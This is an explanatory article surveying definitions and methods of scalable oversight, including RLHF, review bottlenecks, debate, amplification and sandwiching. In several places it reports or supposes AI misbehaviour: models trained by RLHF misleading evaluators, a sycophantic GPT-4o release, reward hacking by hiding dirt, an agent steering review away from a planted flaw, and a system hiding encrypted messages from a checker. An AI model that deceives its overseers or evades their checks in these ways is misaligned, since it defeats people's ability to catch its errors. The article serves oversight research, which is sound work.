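# Competing definitions of scalable oversight

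## What the term is meant to name, and the questions on which definitions differ

In AI safety research, scalable oversight concerns how people can keep judging what AI systems do when the systems produce too much work to check, or work too difficult for the checkers to judge well. A 2016 paper popularized the term for training with limited human judgment, and a 2022 paper shifted its meaning toward overseeing systems that outperform the people supervising them. Researchers now use it in both senses and in several others. Every usage involves an overseer, meaning the person, AI system or combination of the two that does the judging.

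### How a model learns from human judgments

Much of this research starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first train it further on good example answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt and record which one a person prefers. They use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which can score any answer. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives a common formula for relating scores to preferences: if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Finally, the language model answers a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust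 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. People do not score the answers at this stage because paying them to do so would cost too much.

For this to work, three quantities have to stay close together: how good an answer really is, how a person with limited time rates it, and what the reward model predicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the three. When people supply too few judgments, the reward model has to extrapolate to kinds of answer that nobody compared. Its predictions then drift from what people would have said, and training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model overrates. For this reason, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the reward as at best a proxy. When the judgments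 are poor, the ratings differ from the answers' real quality even before the reward model is trained. More judgments will average out careless slips, but the reward model will still learn a mistake that most judges share.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of these ratings were poor judgments, because users sometimes favor an answer that agrees with them, and collecting more ratings would not have helped. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The released model validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

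### Ten thousand code changes

Suppose an AI agent submits 10,000 code changes a week to a company's software. The company's reviewers have time to fully study 200 of them, and they miss some flaws even in those.

Some invented rates show how the two shortages differ. If one change in a hundred has a serious flaw, the agent submits 100 flawed changes a week. A random 200 will contain about two of them, and reviewers who miss a third of the flaws they see will stop one or two. Infallible reviewers with the same hours would stop about two. Enough fallible reviewers to study all 10,000 changes would stop about 67, and the other 33 would go into the software with a reviewer's approval. On these figures, the quantity of review looks like a much bigger problem than its quality. But the figures make the reviewers look too reliable, because the flaws they miss after full study will tend to be subtle,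 and an agent that wanted to plant a flaw would choose a subtle one.

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats the shortage of reviewing time as the central case. It argues that people could eventually understand any particular action, but a project that has to oversee very many actions can spend only a little time on each, which limits how subtle a flaw the overseer can find. A reply in the discussion below the essay gives the example of reviewing an agent's code change. The reviewer needs to understand parts of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, and may have to read back through everything the agent did. The reviewer needs to judge how good the solution is, but does not need to know the best possible one. The essay concedes that the distinction between lacking the resources to check an action and being unable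 to check it disappears if checking one action would take more resources than the whole project. Delays also matter, because an agent waiting for a verdict on a risky action sits idle, and some kinds of training work worse when verdicts arrive late.

Both halves of the example are close to current practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured review in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Among accounts that merged 300 or more changes in a quarter, the share of changes that another person had formally reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to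 below 30%. The drop was smaller, to a median of 40%, in repositories active throughout. About 80% of ordinary contributors' changes without detected AI use were still reviewed, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on these changes had fallen by more than half by June 2026.

As for quality, Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the responsible bugs, which its engineers had let through. For a rougher measure, Wen and colleagues gave computing and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct, and let them run it and write their own tests. The students were wrong 31.3% of the time. After RLHF on the model, the figure rose to 45.7%, which the researchers took as evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. That evidence is in doubt. In *Is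 the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training setup had cut off about a third of the programming prompts. On a separate reading task, it had cut most of the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer. When they repaired one version of the reading task and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the human studies, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 31.3% error rate was measured before the disputed training, so it still indicates how much a hurried reviewer misses.

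### Five questions

Definitions differ on whether the scarce thing is the number of judgments or their quality. The 2016 and 2022 papers lean toward opposite answers, and later work has not settled the question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) studies arguments between AI systems as a way to supervise tasks too complex for people to verify directly. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand, and say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. That claim is a little strong, since the essay on the quantitative problem describes almost exactly that case, but the essay mostly proposes research and reports very little.

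Definitions also differ on what the judgment is for. A training signal is a label, reward or critique that changes how a model behaves. Evaluation means judging a trained model to learn how it behaves, without using the verdict to train it. Monitoring means checking a model's actions while it is in use, usually in large numbers. How useful the company's 200 reviews are depends heavily on which of these roles they serve. They are quite useful for evaluation. If one change in a hundred is flawed, a random 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one flawed change, and if five in a hundred are flawed, the reviewers would almost certainly notice that something was wrong. When used for monitoring, the reviews leave 9,800 changes unread. How useful they are as a training signal depends on how much the agent can learn from 200 verdicts, some of them mistaken.

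OpenAI's flattering model went through training, pre-release testing and monitoring after release. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and such ratings are also among the measures it uses in small trials before release. The trial of this update looked good. The company had no evaluation for flattery, and it saw the problem clearly only when it monitored the released model. A weakness in one kind of judgment can therefore go undetected by two checks that seem separate.

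Work called "scalable oversight" appears in each of these roles. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is about supervision for training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a protocol for use once a system is deployed. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the research organization Transluce, Schwettmann (2025) contrasts continuous measurement of how close a deployed system is to failure with the classic concern of matching human judgments in training. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is about helping non-experts work out what they want from an agent before it starts, which falls outside the three roles.

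Methods also differ in whether they improve the human judgment itself or only what the model learns from it. The company could give its reviewers an AI assistant that points out suspicious lines, or it could look for a way to train on the 200 imperfect verdicts that makes the agent write sound code in the cases nobody reviewed. The second approach relies on generalization, which is how a model behaves on cases its training signal did not cover or covered wrongly. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "scalable oversight" only for training AI systems to help people supervise and treats generalization as a separate direction, while others use the term for both.

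Definitions also differ on whether scalable oversight is a problem, a goal, a family of methods or a process. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats it as a problem. Ji and colleagues treat it as a goal, writing of frameworks to "reach" scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge with AI help, describes a field that designs protocols for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call it a process in their abstract and list it as one of six techniques in the opening paragraph of their introduction. A method or process can be used and still fail, so a company could truthfully say it "does scalable oversight" on its coding agent while most of the flaws go undetected. If the term names a problem or a goal, the company has to show that it is catching the flaws.

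Finally, definitions differ on whether the overseer must be human. For Engels and colleagues, weaker AI systems do the supervising, whereas Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand what they approve and do not accept AI review as a substitute. This difference alone can change how much oversight a project is considered to have. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined code changes written by AI agents and found that, of those with a recorded review, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents, 8.08% only by people, and the rest by both. All of these changes had oversight if AI reviewers count, but fewer than half did if only humans count, although maintainers may also read changes without leaving a comment.

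### Two kinds of progress under one name

Anthropic has published two results on "scalable oversight" that can easily seem like progress on the same problem. The earlier paper, *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), reports that people's judgments improved when they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better on the test questions than the assistant did alone, and better than they did unaided.

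The later one is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which a small, weak model taught a stronger one. The study measured performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel for five more days, reached 0.97. The Claude agents found better ways for the student to learn from the teacher's judgments, but the judgments themselves did not improve. The agents' best method scored 0.47 when Anthropic tried it on coding tasks, and it brought no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

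For the company with 10,000 changes a week, the 2022 result offers some hope that reviewers with an assistant would miss fewer flaws in the 200 changes they study, but no reason to think they could study 2,000. The 2026 result, if it held up on a large model, might lead to an agent that writes better code next month, but it would not help reviewers find flaws in this week's changes, and they would have no more time to look. The company also could not easily compute its own PGR, because the score requires ground truth, the correct verdict on each case, and the company doesn't have this for the flaws its reviewers miss.

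A different line of work starts from that lack. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks beyond any single expert, where a specialist may be able to rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. It uses many of these partial judgments to estimate how often an AI system is correct. With a similar method, the company might learn that about 100 of its 10,000 changes were flawed but still not know which ones.

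## The 2016 definition: training with few human evaluations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the first widely read definition of scalable oversight. It defines the problem as ensuring safe behavior "even given limited access to the true objective function", where the objective function is the rule that scores how well the system has done. This is one of five research problems the paper sets out about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend, and it sorts them by where the design goes wrong. In some, the designer writes down the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person to apply it, but cannot practically do so often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few cases that somebody checked. For example, a company may know that about 100 of its 10,000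 code changes are flawed, but not which ones. Someone could settle the question for any single change by studying it for long enough, but checking every change this way would be impractical. The paper's abstract calls the same problem "scalable supervision".

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. The robot should throw away things that probably belong to nobody, such as a candy wrapper, and put aside things that somebody may want back, such as a cellphone. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would catch mistakes, but the robot cannot ask about every item.

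A cleaning robot's real objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every practice run, so the designers use proxies that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the dirt under a rug does well on both. Amodei and colleagues expected such gaps between proxy and objective to worsen two other problems they described: side effects that the proxy leaves out, and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a trick its designer would reject. They suggested using the true objective occasionally and a proxy often.

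The robot in this example need not be more capable than its overseer. The user can tell whether an office is clean, and can judge this very well given a few hours. The definition also covers a system that outperforms people, as long as people can still judge its work correctly with enough effort. If they can't do so with any amount of effort, the designer has no true objective to consult, even sparingly. The 2022 paper addresses that case.

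### Reward on a tenth of the episodes

Amodei and colleagues proposed a framework called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to earn more. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as cleaning the office once. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (or of the steps within them), but researchers still score it on the reward from every episode.

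Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times and sees its reward for 100 of them. The baseline is to discard the other 900 episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the 100, which Amodei and colleagues expected to be very slow. A better method would also use the 900, for example by training a model on the 100 labeled episodes to predict the reward, then using its predictions for the rest but giving them less weight than real rewards. The robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" closely predicts the result of the detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is easier to check and still a useful guide. It would also have to learn when each proxy stops being reliable. The method succeeds if the agent learns almost as quickly and robustly as it would have with a reward for every episode.

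Amodei and colleagues also thought this arrangement might encourage agents to be open. An agent that rarely sees its true reward needs easily obtained signals that predict it, such as the user's reaction. Hiding a mess under the rug would stop that reaction from predicting the true reward, so the agent has a reason not to do it. This incentive exists only if the detailed inspection includes looking under the rug.

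The rewards might be visible on a random subset of episodes, or the agent might choose when to look. Amodei and colleagues found the second option, a form of active learning, more interesting. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies an agent that tries to maximize its total reward minus a fixed penalty for each look. In the simplest setting, a repeated choice among a few options with unknown average payoffs, the best plan is to look for a while and then stop for good, because information is worth less as the remaining time shrinks. Looking also has no value where the agent has no choice. For example, a chess program gains nothing by learning how good the opening position is, since every game begins there. In the worst case, the penalty makes learning harder. Over n steps, the total loss compared with always choosing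 the best option grows like n^(2/3), instead of n^(1/2) without the penalty, so a run 100 times longer loses about 22 times as much instead of 10.

Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with an easy test, in which an agent learns a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but sees the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The test is whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward on every episode. They thought success was quite likely because the rewards in such tasks are so simple. They suggested trying Atari games next, and then tasks with more complicated rewards, preferably in the real world, where a person might supply the rewards directly.

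*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credits the idea of semi-supervised reinforcement learning to an informal essay by one of its authors, and *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) traces it to Paul Christiano. A related essay, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, explains why human evaluations can be scarce even where data is plentiful. Developers can reuse a database of questions and human-written answers for every new model. But if they want people to score a model's own answers, they need new scores for each model, and again as training changes its answers.

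### Learning from poor signals

The 2016 proposals rely heavily on generalization, which later writers often separate from scalable oversight. Predicting the rewards for 900 episodes from those for 100 others, for example, is generalization. Amodei and colleagues also suggested distant supervision, in which people supply a fact about the decisions in aggregate, or noisy hints about the right grades, instead of grading individual decisions. In language processing, a person might tell a system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write rough rules that each produce many unreliable labels. The estimate that 100 of the 10,000 code changes are flawed would be distant supervision if the company used it to train the agent.

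Another suggestion was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent takes a few broad actions and delegates the details to sub-agents. People rarely give rewards, and only to the top-level agent. It gives its sub-agents frequent artificial rewards for completing the tasks it assigns. Amodei and colleagues noted that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve people's.

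Finn and colleagues focused on generalization. In their version, a self-driving car might receive rewards on closed courses and then have to drive well on public roads, where nobody is scoring it. Unlimited practice on the closed courses would not be enough. Their method treats the agent's own successful runs in the labeled settings as demonstrations, infers a reward that would explain them, and uses that reward to keep training the agent in the unlabeled settings. This worked better than using the original behavior unchanged in the unlabeled settings, and better than training a reward predictor on the labeled settings alone. Within months of the first definition, researchers were already treating the problem as how to get an agent to behave well in settings where it received no rewards during training.

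### How the tests turned out

In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used an early form of RLHF to train agents without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of clips of the agents' behavior, each one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simple simulated robotics tasks, including a version of balancing a pole on a cart. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

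Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games and fell well short on others. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. More comparisons might not have helped with that, so the quality of human judgments may have limited the results even in an experiment designed around their number. Active learning was also partly disappointing, since sending people the pairs of clips on which several reward predictors disagreed most made the results worse on some tasks.

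*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent counterpart of the 10% test. It trained a language model on math problems, rewarding answers that matched a known solution. When a problem had no known solution, the model attempted it several times, and *TraPO* treated the most common answer as correct. Used alone, this method reinforces mistakes the model makes repeatedly. *TraPO* therefore tracked how the model's success rate on each problem with a known solution changed during training, and used a problem without one only if the agreement among the model's answers changed in a similar way.

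| Training data | Average score on six math tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 19.0 |
| 45,000 problems without solutions (best method) | 38.3 |
| 4,000 with solutions | 43.1 |
| 4,000 with solutions and 12,000 without | 45.6 |
| 45,000 with solutions | 45.5 |

This is close to what Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016, though a quarter of the problems in the mixed run had solutions. By Yang and colleagues' own scores, their method trails full supervision on two of the six math tests and ties it on a third, although they claim to beat it on all benchmarks. The baseline that ignores unlabeled data scores 43.1, which already captures about nine-tenths of the gain from full supervision. Amodei and colleagues expected this kind of baseline to learn very slowly, but they were thinking of agents that start from almost nothing, and this model had already learned a good deal of mathematics.

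*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method can match ordinary RLHF using fewer than 20,000 preference comparisons instead of 200,000. The method updates the model as choices arrive and uses its own uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to ask about. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, which is a long extrapolation. A large reward model trained on real human feedback made the choices in place of human raters, and the same model scored the results. The experiment therefore measured how many choices training needs, but could not test whether those choices were right.

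### Cost as the central problem

By 2024, many researchers associated scalable oversight mainly with AI too capable for people to follow. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the shortage of reviewing time is the more central case. He used a working definition of scalable oversight as the problem of developing techniques to "assess whether an action taken or proposed by an AI is good", even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable.

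Shlegeris describes progress as pushing out a frontier, which is the best verdict on an action that current techniques can deliver for each amount of human time. A new technique helps if it gives a better verdict in the same time or an equally good one in less. He doubts that any project will set its per-action budget, the time it allows for each action, near its total resources. He expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a project could miss a dangerous action by such a model if it spent all its resources checking that action, but very plausible that it would miss it on the usual per-action budget. The argument is weaker for systems far beyond human experts. Google DeepMind's later definition of amplified oversight, by contrast, leaves out the problem of having many actions to evaluate and little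 human time for each.

Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of verdicts a fixed budget buys, from latency, the delay before each verdict arrives. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but does not shorten the wait for a verdict on a change that takes a day to study.

Shlegeris's definition has a different goal from the 2016 one. Amodei and colleagues wanted a trained system to behave safely, however the training achieved that, while Shlegeris wants good assessments of actions, which could be used to train an agent or to stop a deployed agent before it carries out a dangerous action. A method that taught an agent to behave safely from poor assessments would satisfy the 2016 definition without improving anyone's ability to assess an action.

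Both accounts also address how much a model learns from each human label. Shlegeris points out that if large models need very few labels, developers may do best to buy far fewer than they do today and spend much more on each. He asked for research on the tradeoff between label quality and quantity, and on how it changes with model size.

### Good labels and cheap labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024) addressed this a few months later in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They say their definition mirrors the 2016 one, which they read as describing the problem of reducing the cost of good supervision. They also hold that scalable oversight includes weak-to-strong generalization, which others dispute.

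The experiments trained the language model Llama-3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions about language and general knowledge. Each correct label had a hypothetical cost of $1. Weak labels, which came from a much smaller model and were often wrong, cost $0.10 each. Llama was trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, with the budget divided between them in different ways.

With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between $256 and $512, a mixture was best, and from about $1,024, only correct labels were. Averaged over three of the tasks, the best accuracy rose from 70% at $65 to 77% at $257 and 87% at $4,097. At $257, about nine in ten labels in the best mixture were weak, so roughly half the money went to each kind. At about $1,025, a mixture with 30% weak labels still had a slightly higher three-task average than correct labels alone, but the weak labels would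 take up only about 4% of the money.

They also tried a version of the active learning suggested in 2016, buying correct labels for the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error. The method saves money but adds delay, because people have to label questions in the middle of training.

The evidence mostly supports what Shlegeris suggested about model size. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts, although other features of the model or the service may explain that result. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern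 for reinforcement learning on math, with larger models learning more from each example, though the advantage levels off as models grow.

Mallen and Belrose acknowledge the limits of their experiments. The models probably already encoded most of the answers, so a few labels only had to train them to output those answers. The experiments covered yes-or-no questions, did not test for accuracy above 99%, and may not resemble work that challenges human experts. They also assumed, as the 2016 definition does, that a correct label can always be bought.

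### The 10,000 changes again

Under the 2016 definition, the company's 200 reviewed changes are the labeled episodes and the other 9,800 are unlabeled. Only 2% are labeled, which makes this a harder test than the proposed 10%. The proxies might be whether the code passes its tests and whether an automated reviewer objects. A random 200 will contain only about two flawed changes, too few to learn much from, so it matters a great deal which changes people review. The company could choose those on which its proxies disagree. It should be wary of letting the agent choose, as the 2016 scheme allows, because an agent trying to hide a flaw would request review of a different change.

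On Shlegeris's account, the company can choose how to divide its reviewing time among changes. Suppose a full study takes an hour, so that the company has 200 hours a week, or an average of 72 seconds per change. It could fully study 200 changes or skim 2,000 for six minutes each. About 20 of those 2,000 would be flawed, so if a skim catches a fifth of flaws, reviewers would stop four a week, compared with one or two by full study. An assistant that doubled the catch rate of a skim would let them stop eight in the same 200 hours. But if the flaws that matter most are too subtle for any skim to catch, full studies are worth more than these totals suggest.

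The skims cost a tenth as much as full studies, the same ratio as in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. At the experiment's prices, the company has $200 to spend on training labels, which falls between the budget where weak labels alone did best and the one where a mixture did best. The comparison is only a loose guide, because about half of the experiment's questions had the answer "yes", while 99% of the company's changes are sound.

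Under both accounts, the verdict of a full study also counts as correct, but the company's reviewers miss a third of the flaws even when they study a change in full. If semi-supervised learning worked perfectly, the agent would learn as much from 200 reviews as from full studies of all 10,000 changes. In those studies, the reviewers would approve about 33 of the 100 flawed changes, and the agent would learn that those were good code.

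## The 2022 definition: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

If the company's reviewers lack the knowledge to recognize flaws, checking every change again would mostly repeat their mistakes. The 2022 definition of scalable oversight concerns such cases, in which people supervise a system that can do the task better than they can, so even their most careful judgments may be wrong. Researchers had worked on this problem for years, mostly under other names.

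### Informed oversight

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out eight research topics. One was "informed oversight", which they described as training a system to act in ways that an intelligent overseer can accurately assess. They distinguished this from scalable oversight, a term Amodei and colleagues had used that year in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for cases where human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight deals with systems that are complex and may deceive the overseer, even if feedback costs little.

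The overseers in their examples are more intelligent than the systems they oversee, and still fail. In one example, a system much less intelligent than its human reader writes novels. It can copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search, and the reader may never find the original. In another, a system draws pictures of cats, and a second system checks them for hidden messages to a third party. Both systems know the third party's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the third party can read. The first system can write an encrypted message into the faintest variations in the image. Those variations should look random in an honest picture, and an encrypted message looks random too, so the second system cannot find it, however intelligent it is. In both cases, the weaker system has the advantage of knowing what it did.

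Taylor and colleagues discussed a remedy that Paul Christiano had suggested, in which the system produces a report along with each action. A system that writes a novel, for example, might list the works it drew on. Developers would have to reward the system for an informative report even when the report exposes plagiarism and lowers the novel's score. The reports would also have to be open-ended enough to reveal offenses the developers had not thought of, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what such reports would look like.

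### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

Three papers from 2018 proposed methods for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided, but none called its own problem scalable oversight. The papers on debate and iterated amplification do not use the term, although both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on how training can produce unintended behavior. The paper on recursive reward modeling uses it only for the 2016 problem of sparse human feedback, which it describes as a narrower version of the problem it addresses. It lists informed oversight among the topics closest to its approach.

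In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. If one agent recommends a vacation in Bali, the other might object that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the first might reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last disputed point, without surveying every argument for every destination. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

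In theory, with perfect play, debate could let a judge who can make only quick checks settle much harder questions than checking a single agent's answer would (in complexity theory terms, all of PSPACE instead of NP). But the original argument allowed the honest debater exponential computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts another weakness, found in experiments with human debaters, where a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one had no short rebuttal.

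Iterated amplification gives the human a team of AI assistants. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and its improved copies help with harder questions in the next round. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person and five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries about how to break up a question, whereas direct training required tens of millions of correct answers. A method meant for judgments that people cannot make alone might therefore also reduce the number of judgments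 they have to make, which is the goal in the 2016 definition. But the experiments could not show whether people can break up messy real questions in this way.

Recursive reward modeling uses agents trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training an agent to write fantasy novels. People could first train helper agents to summarize a plot, check the grammar or assess character development. The user would then judge each novel with the helpers' assistance. If no helper checks some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may do anything with it. The paper also leaves open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

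"Scalable" had meanwhile acquired a second meaning. In 2016, it meant that supervision could keep up with the number of things an agent did. For Leike and colleagues, it meant that supervision could keep up with how well an agent did them, because they wanted alignment techniques that would still work on agents with superhuman performance. This second meaning probably made it easier for later writers to apply the 2016 term to the problem of more capable systems.

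### Three formulations in one paper

Anthropic's 2022 paper, led by Samuel Bowman, made that change explicit, although it words the definition in three ways. The abstract defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The introduction calls it "the ability to provide reliable supervision", through labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* here, though the 2016 definition doesn't depend on how capable the system is. A later passage on methods applies the term to any technique that lets people "reliably use or train" a model that is more capable than they are in important ways but does not reliably do what they want.

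The abstract therefore describes a problem, the introduction an ability, and the later passage a set of techniques. The later passage is also broader, because it includes the word "use". Labels, rewards and critiques are feedback that developers give a model, usually to train it. People can also use a model without changing it, by asking it questions and working out which answers to believe. The first technique on Anthropic's list, an ordinary chat with the model, is an example. The list also includes debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, three methods that were called "scalable oversight techniques" in 2022 although their inventors had not used the name in 2018.

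At the company, a reviewer might question the coding agent about a suspicious change, restart the conversation to see whether it gives the same explanation, and then reject the change. This would count as scalable oversight under the passage on techniques if the agent is more capable than the reviewer in some important way and the method is reliable. It would count more clearly under the introduction's wording if the reviewer's verdict also went back to the agent as a label or critique. If the reviewers could judge any change well but had time for only 200, the company would still have the 2016 problem, but not the 2022 one.

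### Sandwiching

In 2022, researchers had no system that broadly exceeded human abilities, and if they had had one, nobody could have checked whether its supervisors were judging it correctly. Anthropic based its way around this on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is already more capable than typical people but less capable than experts, and involve three parties:

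- The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the skill or knowledge it requires. They try to get the model to do it reliably, with no help from experts, not even from existing expert writing.
- The model has most of the necessary skill or knowledge but does not apply it reliably when someone simply asks.
- The experts stay out of the way until the non-experts have finished, and then judge how well they did.

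For example, a language model may have absorbed more medical research than any single doctor has read, along with much outdated and false advice. People with no medical training would try, without consulting a doctor or a textbook, to get it to give only good advice. Doctors would then judge the result.

Anthropic describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight technique and repeat the process. Finally, they judge whether any technique of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do.

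The goal is a technique dependable enough for non-experts to complete the inner loop correctly on their first attempt, without experts to correct them. People supervising a system that outperforms every expert would be in the same position. But the design needs experts who are still better than the model, so it will suit fewer tasks as models improve.

### The experiment

Anthropic simplified the design for its first test. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of texts of about 5,000 words. These texts normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant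 passages.

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Anthropic excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher unaided than the other four (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and had also beaten the model. Sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply, which apparently wasn't true of these two.

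| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without the assistant | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best condition | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Individuals with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people's weighted vote, without the assistant | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Four people's weighted vote, with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

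In the best model condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times per question and gave the answer from the version its reward model scored highest. On MMLU, its prompt also included five sample questions with answers. Assisted individuals still scored about ten points higher on both tasks. Each condition had only 100 questions, so the choice of questions could have shifted the participants' scores by several points. But they gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY over their unaided scores, which is probably too much for the choice of questions to explain.

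The vote weighted each person's answer by their confidence in it. On MMLU, four people voting without the assistant did as well as the best model condition, so part of the assisted group's success there came from combining answers. On QuALITY, voting without the assistant barely helped.

Participants worked out their own ways of handling the model. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking about the question, so that a confident wrong answer would not sway them. They also used a separate conversation to ask whether each answer choice was true, because the model tended to stick to its mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched for them in the text. That check works only when people have a source to check the model's answer against.

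### Confident mistakes

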